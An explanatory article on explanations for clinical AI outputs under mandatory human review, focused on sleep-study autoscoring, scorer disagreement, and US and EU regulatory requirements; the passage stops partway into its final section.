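# What AI explanations must provide when a clinical professional reviews every output

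## Machine scoring and the professional who must check it

In several kinds of clinical work, a qualified person must check the software's output before anyone acts on it. This is called mandatory review when a rule, a professional standard or the product's own label requires the check. The reviewer may be a technologist, a pharmacist or a physician, and can change any output. An explanation is any information that appears with an output about why the software produced it or how far to rely on it. Unusually, a reader under mandatory review will inspect the output whether or not the explanation is any good. People who build clinical software need to know what an explanation should give this reader, and researchers have studied that question more closely in sleep medicine than in other fields.

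### One night in a sleep laboratory

Polysomnography (PSG) is an overnight recording of many body signals at once. Electrodes pick up brain waves (the electroencephalogram, or EEG), eye movements, the heartbeat and muscle tone in the chin and legs. *Analysis of Interrater Reliability and Interpretive Discrepancies in Polysomnography Scoring* (Choi, Ha and colleagues, 2026) also lists sensors for airflow, breathing effort, blood oxygen, snoring and body position. A sleep technologist then scores the recording, which means labelling it by eye according to the manual of the American Academy of Sleep Medicine (AASM), whose rules current practice follows.

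Sleep is scored in 30-second stretches called epochs. An eight-hour recording has 960 epochs, and each gets one of five labels. W is wakefulness. N1 is the drowsy transition between waking and sleep. N2 shows spindles (short bursts of faster waves) and K-complexes (single large waves), and N3 is deep sleep with large slow waves. R is rapid eye movement (REM) sleep. Sleep can change stage partway through an epoch, so an epoch can contain parts of two stages but still get a single label. A chart of the labels over the night is called a hypnogram.

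The technologist also marks events such as arousals, apneas and hypopneas. An arousal is a brief, wake-like disturbance. The AASM definition requires an abrupt shift in EEG frequency that lasts at least three seconds and follows at least ten seconds of sleep; in REM sleep, the chin muscle must also tense (Pitkänen, Huttunen and colleagues, 2026, *Automated deep learning-based arousal detection agrees with ten expert scorers*). Apneas are pauses in breathing, and hypopneas are partial reductions. Their number per hour of sleep, the apnea–hypopnea index, sets the severity of sleep apnea: under 5 is no apnea, 5 to 15 mild, 15 to 30 moderate, and 30 or more severe. A hypopnea may count only because an arousal accompanies it, so a doubtful arousal can affect the diagnosis.

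A physician interprets the finished scoring and makes the diagnosis. Scoring one night can take up to two hours, which is the main reason for autoscoring. Software labels the stages and events, usually before the technologist begins. In *Temporal and sleep stage‐dependent agreement in manual scoring of respiratory events*, Pitkänen, Pitkänen and colleagues (2024) had their scorers run the automatic analysis first and then correct it, to reproduce everyday practice.

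### Three roles for the same software

Autoscoring can play different roles for the person who uses it, and an argument about explanations may hold for one role but not another.

Software can advise professionals while leaving the decision to them from the start. *World of ScoreCraft* (Holm, Óskarsson and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 16 technologists saw a suggested stage on half the epochs in some sessions but still entered every label themselves.

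Software can also score the whole night before a technologist checks it, as happens under mandatory review. The technologist goes through the labels and changes any that look wrong, so an epoch that gets no attention keeps the software's label.

Software can also do the scoring alone. In *Scoring sleep with artificial intelligence enables quantification of sleep stage ambiguity*, Bakker, Ross and colleagues (2022) tested a Philips autoscoring system against groups of 6 to 12 scorers and concluded that its sleep staging is ready for the physician without manual adjustment. A physician would still read the result, but nobody would check the epochs. Several of the researchers, including the first author, worked for Philips.

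Some proposals mix these roles. In selective review, the reviewer checks only the outputs that the software marks as uncertain, so the software acts alone on the rest. Tripathi, Nasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Analysis of the AASM Inter-Scorer Reliability Gold Standard Polysomnogram Dataset*, suggest a similar arrangement for CAISR, a system that scores sleep stages, arousals, breathing events and limb movements. CAISR would score first, and people would review flagged or ambiguous events.

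The purpose of an explanation depends on the reader's role. Someone who receives advice and has not made up their mind needs reasons to believe it. A technologist with 960 labels to verify has the raw signals on the same screen, is competent to read them, and needs to judge quickly whether each label is right. Even an accurate account of the model's reasoning slows the review if it takes longer to read than the brain waves do. An explanation that makes every label look sensible is worse, because it does the same for the wrong labels, which the review is meant to catch.

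Professionals in other clinical fields also review the work of machines. In cervical cytology, imaging software selects the fields of a slide most likely to contain abnormal cells, and a cytotechnologist examines them. In blood laboratories, digital microscopes sort images of white cells by type, and a technologist confirms or changes the classification. Electrocardiographs print a proposed reading of the heart trace, which a physician confirms or overrules. In pharmacies, software or a dispensing machine prepares or checks an order, and a pharmacist verifies it before it reaches the patient.

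### The vocabulary of explanation and checking

Suppose the software labels epoch 412 as N2 and highlights a spindle eleven seconds in and a K-complex near the end as the basis for the label. This is a local explanation, meaning that it explains one output. A common way to produce one is feature attribution, which scores each part of the input by how much it affected the model's output. Here, the seconds around the spindle would score high and the eye channels close to zero. A global explanation describes the model's overall behaviour, for example that it separates N2 from N3 mainly by the size of the slow waves and often mislabels quiet wakefulness as N1.

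The 0.62 next to the label is a confidence score, the model's estimate of how likely the label is to be right. If the model is well calibrated, about 62 of every 100 labels with that score are correct. A badly calibrated model can give a score of 0.95 to labels that are wrong a third of the time.

Suppose epoch 413 shows rapid eye movements and a slack chin muscle, the signs of REM sleep, but the software has again assigned N2. After forty good labels in a row, the technologist accepts this one too, though they would have written R if they had scored the epoch from scratch. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The error detection rate is the share of wrong labels that the reviewer notices. If a night contains 40 wrong labels and the reviewer notices 30, the rate is 75%.

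Experimenters vary what the reviewer sees and when. With black-box assistance, the reviewer sees machine suggestions without explanations; white-box assistance adds the explanations. With start assistance, the reviewer sees the suggestions from the outset. In a quality-control pass, the reviewer sees them only after scoring unaided, which leaves a record of the reviewer's initial judgment.

Two measures of accuracy recur. The F1 score, from 0 to 1, suits events such as arousals because it combines misses and false alarms:

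F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

If a scorer marks 20 arousals and the software marks 25, of which 15 match, there are 10 false alarms and 5 misses, and F1 is 30/45, or 0.67. Macro-F1 computes the score separately for each class and averages the results, sometimes on a scale to 100, so that a rare stage like N1 weighs as much as N2. The other measure is kappa (κ), which discounts the agreement that two scorers would reach by chance:

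κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

### How far trained scorers disagree

All of these measures need a reference scoring, the human labels that researchers use to judge both software and reviewers. But human labels differ a lot.

Nikkonen, Somaskandhan and colleagues (2023) had ten scorers from seven centres in Europe and Australia label the sleep stages in the same 50 recordings, and took the most common label for each epoch as the majority score (*Multicentre sleep‐stage scoring agreement in the Sleep Revolution project*). On average, a scorer matched the majority in 86% of epochs. All ten chose the same stage in 48%. Agreement was highest for REM sleep (κ 0.86) and lowest for N1 (κ 0.41); all ten agreed on N1 in only 141 epochs, 0.3% of the total. One scorer found 3,023 minutes of N1 across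 the 50 nights and another found 987. Local habits seem to affect scoring, since the three pairs of scorers who shared a centre had the three highest pairwise agreements (κ 0.78 to 0.85), while the lowest for any pair was 0.58.

Unanimity becomes rarer as the number of scorers grows. In the three datasets of Bakker and colleagues, every scorer agreed on 46% of epochs with six scorers, 38% with nine and 32% with twelve. The curve they fitted to this decline, 98 × n^(−0.44) per cent for n scorers, predicts about 36% for ten. The Sleep Revolution group did better than that, but its scorers still agreed unanimously on less than half of the epochs. Scorers' totals for a single patient can also differ widely. *Overview of the hypnodensity approach to scoring sleep* reports that twelve scorers assessed the recording of a 76-year-old man with sleep apnea. Their totals ranged from 23.5 to 134 minutes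 for N1 and from 0 to 67 minutes for deep sleep.

Carelessness explains little of this disagreement. In *Staging Sleep in Polysomnograms*, Younes, Raneri and Hanly (2016) had two experienced technologists score 56 recordings and then, months later, edit their own work in the light of feedback, which helps to separate slips from settled differences of judgement. A follow-up, *Minimizing interrater variability in staging sleep by use of computer-derived features* (Younes and Hanly, 2016), attributed less than a quarter of the differences to lapses of attention and scoring bias, a scorer's consistent tendency to favour one stage. Most came from equivocal epochs, whose features fit two or three stages. When Younes and Hanly used computer measurements of sleep depth, slow waves, spindles and K-complexes to modify the manual scores, agreement between the scorers rose from 78.9% to 96.5%. This is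 stronger evidence of improved consistency than of improved accuracy, because two people who apply the same measurement will agree whether or not its cutoff between stages is correct.

Tripathi and colleagues measured agreement with a better panel, using the AASM's own training programme, which holds 200 chosen epochs from each of 57 recordings. Five senior experts had set the official answers, and an average of 6,818 programme users, mostly technicians and trainees, had scored each epoch. Three further technicians and CAISR then scored the same epochs. Each entry below gives agreement with the panel, with κ in brackets.

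| Scorer | Sleep stages | Arousals | Breathing events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer of the crowd | 93.5% (0.88) | 97.5% (0.83) | 96.1% (0.78) |
| Three technicians, lowest to highest | 75.6–88.8% (0.57–0.80) | 90.1–92.2% (0.43–0.54) | 86.6–90.4% (0.31–0.49) |
| CAISR | 82.1% (0.70) | 87.8% (0.45) | 83.2% (0.34) |

The percentages for arousals overstate every scorer's performance. Only 952 of the 11,400 epochs contained an arousal, so a scorer who never marked one would match the panel in 91.6% of epochs. That is a higher percentage than two of the three technicians achieved, but the scorer's κ would be zero.

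The pooled answers of thousands of scorers come close to the panel's, which suggests that much of an individual's difference from the experts is random variation that averages out. Some of the agreement may be learned, though, because users join the programme to compare themselves with the panel. The dataset also keeps only each group's final answer, so it doesn't show how divided the five experts were, and Tripathi and colleagues note that its signals are cleaner than those of ordinary clinical recordings. In any case, a laboratory has one technologist per recording rather than a crowd, and that person may score like the best of the three or the worst.

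Events are harder to score consistently than sleep stages. In the Sleep Revolution recordings, Pitkänen and colleagues found a median F1 of 0.57 among the ten scorers for arousals, counting a detection as a hit if it overlapped with the other scorer's arousal. Their model reached 0.61 against the same scorers. For breathing events, the 2024 study of the same recordings found a second-by-second κ of 0.32. That test is strict, because clinical scoring does not depend on the exact second at which an event begins or ends, and agreement on the apnea–hypopnea index was high. Even so, only 34% of participants fell into the same severity category with all ten scorers, and the share judged free of sleep apnea ranged from 26% to 52% depending on the scorer. Many participants were mild cases near a threshold, where one event per hour decides the category. The result is awkward for machine-assisted work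 because these scorers had all run the automatic analysis before they began correcting.

Agreement can be much higher. In a study by Choi and colleagues, three scorers with at least ten years of experience each reached a κ of 0.93 on stages and 0.87 on arousals across 30 patients. They had trained together on the current manual just before the study, but their agreement on stages still fell to 0.86 in patients with severe sleep apnea, whose sleep is more broken. To calibrate four scorers from different institutions, the Japanese project described in *Automated sleep stage and event detection algorithms using quality-controlled polysomnography annotations* set a target of 85% agreement with a lead scorer on healthy sleepers and 80% on people with disordered breathing. Some recordings needed about four rounds of rescoring. Laboratories can evidently train much of the disagreement away, at least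 among people who follow the same lead scorer, but the multicentre figures are a better guide to agreement without such training.

### When a change is not a correction

Because scorers disagree with one another, a reviewer's change to the software's label may not correct an error. If software returned the exact majority label of the ten Sleep Revolution scorers for every epoch of an eight-hour night, a typical member of that group, scoring independently, would still differ from it in about 14% of epochs, or some 130 labels. Changing any of those labels to match that scorer's own would make the scoring worse by the majority's standard.

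The same holds for real software in the AASM comparison. CAISR matched the panel in 82.1% of stage epochs, and the technicians averaged 82.2%. A reviewer who replaced every label they disagreed with would end up with their own accuracy. For the best technician, that would be a gain of nearly seven percentage points over the software, and for the weakest, a loss of more than six. Real reviewers see the machine's label first and do not override it every time they would have scored differently, so these figures are outer bounds rather than forecasts.

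Some changes correct clear errors, such as when the software scored R but the patient was awake, and any competent scorer would make them. Others replace one defensible label with another, such as moving an epoch from N2 to N3 when half the profession would leave it alone, and the next reviewer might move it back. This second kind of change can still matter to the patient if it shifts a total across a clinical threshold. But it cannot count as a detected error, and a technologist who lets the epoch stand has not shown automation bias. A study that judges reviewers against one person's labels will mix the two kinds of change together.

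High agreement between reviewers does not show that they checked the machine's scoring carefully. *Computer-assisted analysis of polysomnographic recordings improves inter-scorer associated agreement and scoring times* (2022) cites earlier work by Anderer and colleagues in which κ between scorers rose from 0.76 to 0.99 once they rescored their hypnograms semi-automatically. Two reviewers who start from the same machine draft can reach the same κ by both correcting it well or by both leaving it alone.

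Software can at least indicate which epochs are open to judgement. The Philips system gives a probability for each stage, so an epoch may appear as 0.6 N3 and 0.4 N2 where a hypnogram would show only N3. Bakker and colleagues compared these probabilities with the split of votes among their human scorers. The intraclass correlation, which measures agreement between two sets of numbers, was 0.91. For N1, the stage on which people disagree most, it was between 0.72 and 0.74.

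## What laws, regulators and professional bodies require

Papers on autoscoring often describe human review as mandatory without identifying who requires it. In the United States, the device regulator, the AASM and insurers each impose part of the duty, and each binds a different party. European law adds its own duties, some of which do not apply yet. Nearly all of these bodies expect somebody to check the software's output, but far fewer require anybody to explain it.

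### The review wording in product clearances

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates scoring software as a medical device. Makers usually reach the market through a 510(k) clearance, which requires them to show that the product is substantially equivalent to a device already on sale (its predicate). FDA files autoscoring software under the product code OLZ, whose official definition, reproduced in RegDataLab's *OLZ*, ends "All output subject to verification by qualified user". FDA's *TPLC*, a public database of device records, shows the same wording at the end of the definition for a related category, software that marks seizures in long EEG recordings. Verification is therefore part of each category's definition, whichever company makes the product.

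Clearances for individual products vary in how firmly they state the duty. The summary for Onera SleepMap, which FDA (2026) cleared in March, is the strictest, requiring sleep analysts and physicians to visually inspect the signals and all the automatic labels before any result enters a report. But the company wrote that summary. The official indications for use, which define what FDA has cleared, are milder and make the scoring "subject to verification by a qualified clinician". SleepMap does not detect central apneas, in which breathing stops because the effort to breathe stops, so the reviewer has to find and mark them by hand, and no explanation of the software's labels will help with that.

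FDA (2024) cleared SleepStageML, from Beacon Biosignals, on the condition that all outputs are "subject to review by a qualified clinician", which can mean a sleep technician or registered technologist as well as a physician. A clinic sends Beacon a recording, receives it back with a stage label on each epoch, and opens it in its own viewing software. The model uses only the EEG, but a careful reviewer can also catch errors using the eye and chin channels, on which the AASM's definition of REM sleep partly depends. The clearance also lets Beacon update the model within agreed limits without a new submission, so what a technologist has learned about its usual mistakes may go out of date.

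Other clearances are less strict about review. According to the summary for SOMNUM version 3, which FDA (2026) cleared in June, physicians "can review, edit, or delete" the automatic events, and a physician must supervise the software's use. The quoted wording allows physicians to edit events but does not require them to inspect each one. The same summary quotes the indications for a later version of EnsoSleep, a widely cited predicate, under which a clinician should manually review central apneas and all events can be edited. An earlier EnsoSleep clearance made every automatically scored event subject to verification.

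The 2020 clearance of Philips's Sleepware G3 does not mention a technologist in its description of the scoring. According to Innolitics, a regulatory consultancy that indexes FDA records, the software's Somnolyzer algorithms are meant to produce an output "ready for review and interpretation by a physician". This fits the role Bakker and colleagues proposed for the same company's software. The general OLZ wording still calls for verification by a qualified user, but a physician could arguably satisfy it without reviewing each epoch individually.

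This wording binds the manufacturer, who may market the software only for the cleared use and must label it truthfully. FDA does not regulate the practice of medicine, and the clearance itself places no direct duty on the technologist. However, a laboratory that passes unreviewed scoring to a physician departs from the labelled use, which could count against it in a negligence claim. The review wording also doesn't set a minimum time or require the reviewer to open every epoch. In cytology, by contrast, federal laboratory rules limit the number of slides a cytotechnologist may examine in a day.

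### Accreditation and payment

The AASM sets requirements for sleep laboratories directly through accreditation. By its own count, it accredits 2,300 sleep centres, which must score by its manual and regularly compare their scorers with a reference. These requirements don't bind unaccredited centres. The manual also gives reviewers the criteria for checking a label. If the software labels an epoch N2, the technologist checks whether the epoch meets the manual's rule for N2, regardless of why the software chose that label.

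Insurers make it harder for sleep facilities to do without accreditation. Several of the regional contractors that help run Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, pay for sleep studies only if the facility is accredited and a physician with sleep-medicine credentials interprets the result. The standard billing code for overnight polysomnography also requires a technologist to attend the recording and watch the patient and the sensors. This attendance requirement does not cover checking the scoring afterwards.

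Payment rules affect which scoring errors matter. Medicare covers a continuous positive airway pressure machine, the usual treatment for sleep apnea, when the patient has at least 15 apneas and hypopneas per hour, or from 5 to 14 with certain symptoms or related conditions. Medicare counts a hypopnea only if blood oxygen falls by at least 4%, whereas under the AASM's recommended rule an arousal can be enough without that fall. A falsely marked arousal can therefore raise the AASM index and leave the Medicare index unchanged. A reviewer with little time would want to know which index the report will use. However, these payment conditions don't require the technologist to compare each machine label with the signals.

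### The American exemption for decision support

The most detailed US text on explaining software to clinicians sits in an exemption from device regulation. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress took some decision-support software out of the legal definition of a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document, sets out how the agency reads that exemption. Software must meet all four criteria to qualify:

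1. It is not intended to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory diagnostic device, or a pattern or signal from a system that takes measurements from the body.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a test result, a patient's diagnosis or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional, or gives them recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
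4. It enables the professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when they decide about a patient.

FDA issued the guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced it on 29 January with a version that made one minor correction, deleting a reference to time-critical decisions from two pages. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) had noticed in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, their commentary on the first version, that FDA left one such reference in the discussion of criterion 3 after cutting the others. The correction probably removed it.

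Under criterion 4, on independent review, FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the purpose, the intended user and the intended patients. It should also identify the inputs, how to obtain them and how good they need to be. A plain-language description should cover the general method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies, in enough detail for a professional to judge whether the tool suits their own patients. The output should present relevant facts about the individual patient and point out what is unknown, such as a missing or corrupted input. FDA also wants makers to avoid information overload by putting the details that matter most to the decision first and keeping the rest available.

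Most of that list is information about the system as a whole, but one of FDA's worked examples shows that the agency also expects something closer to a local explanation. In it, hypothetical software reads a patient's records after a mammogram and lists options for follow-up. The software has a clear purpose, a defined user, a non-urgent use and a training set of 100,000 cases from ten sites. It still fails criterion 4 because the maker does not adequately disclose which inputs the software takes from the record, and gives the clinician no information on whether the development and validation data were independent or on the key variables behind the recommendation.

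By contrast, one example that passes is a tool that suggests follow-up options for people with chronic lung disease based on their age and daily step counts. It shows the clinician the patient's average beside those of similar people, and how many days of data are missing. This explanation is modest, but it gives the clinician something to check.

When FDA judges whether independent review is possible, it also considers how far the software automates the task and how urgent the decision is. It says software for critical, time-sensitive decisions cannot meet criterion 4, because the professional is unlikely to have time to examine the basis for its recommendation. FDA's stated reason is automation bias, which can lead people to follow wrong advice or to miss something because no prompt appeared. FDA says urgency makes this bias worse. The law firm Cooley objects in *Automation Bias and Clinical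 Practice* that FDA supports the concern with a single journal article, published by an aeronautics institute in 2004. That is a fair criticism of the citation, but it doesn't show that the concern is mistaken.

Covington, another law firm, points out that FDA has also left "time-critical" undefined since the 2022 version of the guidance. The agency's examples suggest that a forecast of cardiovascular events at some unspecified future time can escape oversight, while a forecast for the next 24 hours cannot. These examples address only urgency that comes from the patient's condition. FDA's reasoning about insufficient time also applies to a technologist who has three recordings to verify before lunch, but sleep apnea can usually wait a day, so the agency's test would not obviously treat the scoring as time-critical.

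Lawyers disagree a little about how demanding the new text is. Gonzalez and Newberger, who advise device companies, found the disclosures in the 2022 version virtually impossible in practice and think the 2026 version recommends less detail. Covington emphasises the continuity between the two versions and sees mainly a stronger interest in usability. The document is not binding. FDA states that "should" in its guidance means a recommendation, and makers may satisfy the statute in another way.

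### Why this standard does not reach autoscoring

Criterion 1 excludes software that analyses signals, and a sleep recording consists of signals. FDA counts repeated or sequential measurements as a pattern and gives the electrocardiogram as an example. The guidance does not name autoscoring, but it gives a similar example: software that analyses breathing patterns from a sleep apnea monitor to diagnose sleep apnea. FDA considers that software a device because it fails the first three criteria. The example does not mention criterion 4, so under the guidance's own convention the reader should assume that the software meets it. The software is still a device, because a good explanation does not exempt software that analyses signals.

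The standard is also a condition for avoiding regulation, not a general rule for clinical software. If a maker of treatment-recommendation software explains too little, FDA treats the product as a device, and the maker needs clearance or another legal route to market. Autoscoring software is already treated as a device, so its maker has to satisfy the clearance process and the labelling rules. The review wording quoted above describes who verifies the output and what they can change, but does not mention showing the reviewer why the software chose a label.

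Other reviewers are in the same position as the sleep technologist. FDA's examples of devices include software that counts and examines blood cells in digital images and software that detects abnormal rhythms in an electrocardiogram. By contrast, FDA lists warnings about drug interactions and allergies among the functions that can qualify for the exemption if they also meet criterion 4. A pharmacist who checks an interaction alert may therefore receive information that FDA has asked for, while a technologist who checks 960 sleep labels depends on what the manufacturer chooses to display.

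The division has an odd consequence for products that combine both kinds of function. FDA treats a physician's annotated report of an electrocardiogram as medical information, although the underlying trace is a pattern. By analogy, a program that suggested treatments after reading only the physician's sleep report might qualify for the exemption, and would then have to make its basis reviewable. The software that produced the report's labels would not qualify, so that condition would not apply to it.

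### AASM certification and the demand for measured performance

The AASM considers FDA clearance insufficient for a different reason. In its *Autoscoring Certification Program*, it objects that the 510(k) process compares a product with an older one and does not really validate it. Companies also tend to rely on data they collected themselves, which can mean small samples and routine cases. Steve Van Hout, the academy's executive director, told the trade magazine Sleep Review that the companies' tests varied widely and did not clearly define acceptable performance, as Arnett reports.

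Recent clearances show that the evidence can be better than this description suggests. Beacon tested SleepStageML on recordings from 100 patients, split equally among the four categories of apnea severity, and compared its output with the majority label of three technologists who had scored independently. SOMNUM's maker used 100 recordings from four US sleep centres and the same majority rule. Only 2.1% of its 92,383 epochs had no majority, and more than half of those involved N1. Three scorers lack a majority only when each picks a different stage, so the low figure does not by itself show close agreement. According to the summary, the performance figures rest on epochs where a consensus was possible and may overstate how well the software performs in ambiguous cases.

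The American Academy of Sleep Medicine piloted its certification of sleep-scoring software in 2023. The pilot covered only sleep stages, and 11 scorers supplied the reference scoring for just over 100 studies. Makers paid $7,500 to apply. The full programme opened in April 2026 and tests software on more than 140 adult studies from accredited centres, scored by a panel of 14 registered technologists. A company can seek certification for scoring sleep stages, arousals, breathing events or leg movements, or for all four. The software must have FDA clearance or be in the process of obtaining it, and must be able to score a full night from the raw recording. Certification lasts three years. EnsoSleep version 8.3 received the first full certification, which runs from October 2026 to October 2029.

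The academy looks for accuracy comparable to manual scoring by trained professionals. Its account of the evaluation includes nothing about explanations, confidence scores or the screen on which a technologist would check the output. A program that gave no reasons for its labels could therefore pass if the labels were accurate enough. The academy does not argue that sound validation can replace explanation, although there is a reasonable case for that view.

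A certification standard of "comparable to manual scoring" allows for the variation among human scorers. Software that did as well as the average technician in Tripathi and colleagues' comparison would still differ from the expert panel on about 170 epochs in an eight-hour night, and the technologist could not tell from the certificate which ones. Magdy Younes, who founded a company that makes scoring software, told Arnett that even the best systems need editing and that sending their report straight to the doctor is not a good idea. His warning carries some weight because he has a commercial interest in the software's success.

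The programme binds only the companies that choose to apply. It could still have a wide effect if accredited centres come to prefer certified products, because software makers would then compete on how closely their products agree with human scorers. They would have no similar reason to compete on how quickly a technologist can find the remaining errors.

### Source attributes in health-record systems

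Another US regulation, HTI-1, issued in 2024 by the federal office for health information technology, covers predictive tools in electronic health records. It requires developers of certified record systems to give users access to 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool they supply, including its purpose, training data, uses to avoid, known risks, fairness tests and measured performance. These attributes describe the tool in general, so a clinician would not learn from them why it produced a particular result.

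In December 2025 the same office proposed a deregulatory rule, HTI-5, that would remove the source-attribute requirements. They remain in force until a final rule removes them, so developers should check the current text of the certification criterion for decision support (45 CFR 170.315(b)(11)). The outcome will make little difference to sleep scoring, because technologists usually work in specialised polysomnography software, whose makers are not subject to the requirements unless the tool reaches users as part of a certified record system.

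### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's general AI law, the AI Act of 2024, requires transparency and human oversight and puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. A medical device that contains AI counts as high-risk if an independent body has to assess it before sale. EU device law generally requires this assessment for software that informs diagnosis, so autoscoring would normally count as high-risk.

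Article 13 sets out what the maker must tell the deployer, the Act's term for the organisation that uses the system. The system has to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover its purpose, its accuracy, foreseeable risks and the arrangements for human oversight. They must also describe, "where applicable", any technical capability of the system to provide information relevant to explaining its output, such as a feature that highlights spindles. This is weaker than a duty to explain every label, because a maker whose software has no such capability can argue that the clause does not apply. That maker would still have to show that users can interpret the output.

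Article 14 addresses the reviewer's task more directly. It requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes understanding the system's limits, interpreting its output correctly and being able to disregard or reverse it. Those people must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Makers can choose how to meet these requirements. Feature attributions might help, but so might a well-placed confidence score or a screen that makes the raw signals easier to inspect. If an explanation increased automation bias, Article 14 would be a reason to leave it out.

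Article 26 requires the deployer, here the hospital or sleep laboratory, to follow the system's instructions, monitor its performance and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An employer must also tell workers before introducing a high-risk system at the workplace. The article sets no minimum review time per recording. A laboratory that gave its technologists ten minutes to review a whole night's recording would have trouble claiming it had supported them properly, but this is an inference from the general word "support", and no court has tested it.

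Ordinary autoscoring in a sleep clinic falls under Articles 13, 14 and 26 of the Act, but not under Article 86, the right to explanation. Article 86 entitles a person to clear and meaningful explanations of the part an AI system played in a decision and of the main elements of that decision, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful. The right applies only to uses listed in Annex III. These include some health-related uses, such as emergency triage and deciding who is eligible for public healthcare, but medical devices become high-risk by a separate route.

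None of these duties applies to autoscoring yet, because the EU postponed them in its Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems for the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in regulated products, including medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026). Systems already on sale when the duties begin are generally exempt until their makers change the design significantly, so some laboratories may keep using exempt software for years.

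In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a reform of device law that would move medical devices to a different part of the Act's product list. Articles 13, 14 and 26 would no longer apply to them directly. Instead, the Commission would take the Act's requirements into account when it wrote detailed rules under device law. If lawmakers adopt the plan before August 2028, these articles may never apply to autoscoring in their present form.

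### When a human signature leaves a decision automated

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, protects the patient. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include cases where the person has given explicit consent, and the conditions are stricter for decisions that rest on health data. People subject to such a decision can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" under Article 15(1)(h).

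A sleep study can have consequences of this kind. Under EU driving-licence rules, a driver with suspected moderate or severe sleep apnea syndrome needs further medical advice before getting or renewing a licence. Under these rules, moderate disease starts at 15 events per hour, combined with excessive daytime sleepiness. It is harder to say whether a decision still rests solely on automated processing after a technologist and a physician have signed the report.

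Under guidelines that European data-protection authorities revised in 2018, human involvement must be meaningful rather than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. A technologist clearly has the competence, and the software lets them change any label, but they might not look at the signals. If a laboratory's reviewers routinely approved a night's recording without opening it, their signatures would probably not take the result outside Article 22.

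The Court of Justice of the European Union broadened the article's scope in its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023 (C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a score for a woman whose bank then refused her a loan. The agency argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is an automated decision when the recipient "draws strongly" on it to enter, refuse or end a contract. It reasoned that people would otherwise be left without an explanation, because the agency would not owe one for a decision it had not made and the bank would not know how the score was calculated.

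Some autoscoring is similar in that one company computes the labels and a clinic acts on them. But the technologist has the entire recording and can replace every label, while the bank in SCHUFA had no practical way to reconstruct the score it received. SCHUFA also concerned contracts, and the Court has not applied its reasoning to a diagnosis. The ruling would be most relevant to a clinic that received only an apnea–hypopnea index and acted on it almost every time.

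A low rate of changes would be poor evidence of whether the reviewer checked the labels. A reviewer who leaves 950 of 960 labels unchanged may have checked all of them and found those 950 acceptable, or may have checked very few. The Court has not set a threshold for how often a human must disagree with a machine, and such a threshold would make little sense in sleep medicine because qualified scorers differ so much. Records of which epochs the reviewer opened, and for how long, would be better evidence.

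If Article 22 does apply, a February 2025 ruling shows what the patient can ask for. In Dun and Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach the result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. It might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the outcome. If the company claims a trade secret, it must disclose the protected information to the authority or court, which weighs both sides' interests.

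For a patient with an index of 15.4, such an explanation could be that one fewer event per hour would have meant a mild diagnosis. The patient can then see how close the result was to the cutoff and may have grounds to contest the diagnosis. The explanation is of little use to the technologist, who has to check whether a hypopnea the software marked at 3.12 a.m. actually occurred.

### The texts compared

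| Text | Whom it binds | Explanation of one output | Information about the system | Proof of performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA clearance and product code OLZ | Makers of autoscoring software | No; output must be open to verification | Yes, in the labelling | Yes, relative to an older device |
| AASM accreditation and scoring manual | Accredited sleep centres | No | No | Of the human scorers |
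| Medicare payment rules | Providers who bill Medicare | No | No | No |
| Criterion 4 of the US exemption | Makers who want the exemption; not autoscoring | Yes, as a recommendation | Yes, as a recommendation | Yes, a summary of validation results |
| AASM certification | Makers who apply | No | No | Yes, against 14 technologists |
| HTI-1 source attributes (removal proposed) | Developers of certified health-record systems | No | Yes | Yes, as part of the disclosure |
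| AI Act, Article 13 (devices: August 2028) | Makers of high-risk systems | Only a description of any such capability | Yes | Yes, stated accuracy |
| AI Act, Article 14 (devices: August 2028) | Makers of high-risk systems | Not as such; users must be able to interpret the output | Yes, enough for oversight | No |
| AI Act, Article 26 (devices: August 2028) | Hospitals and laboratories that use them | No | Notice to workers | Monitoring during use |
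| AI Act, Article 86 | Users of systems listed in Annex III; not ordinary autoscoring | Yes, for the affected person | The system's role in the decision | No |
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Organisations that make solely automated decisions about people | Yes, for the affected person | Yes, the logic involved | No |

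## What an explanation can add when every output is checked anyway

The rules that govern autoscoring rarely require an explanation, so to be worth its space on the screen, an explanation should make the reviewer's check quicker or more likely to catch a mistake.

### Checking an answer and working it out

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the machine's answer, and that checking the answer must take less effort than working it out from scratch. The paper's measure of success is complementary performance, where the person and the machine together do better than either would alone.

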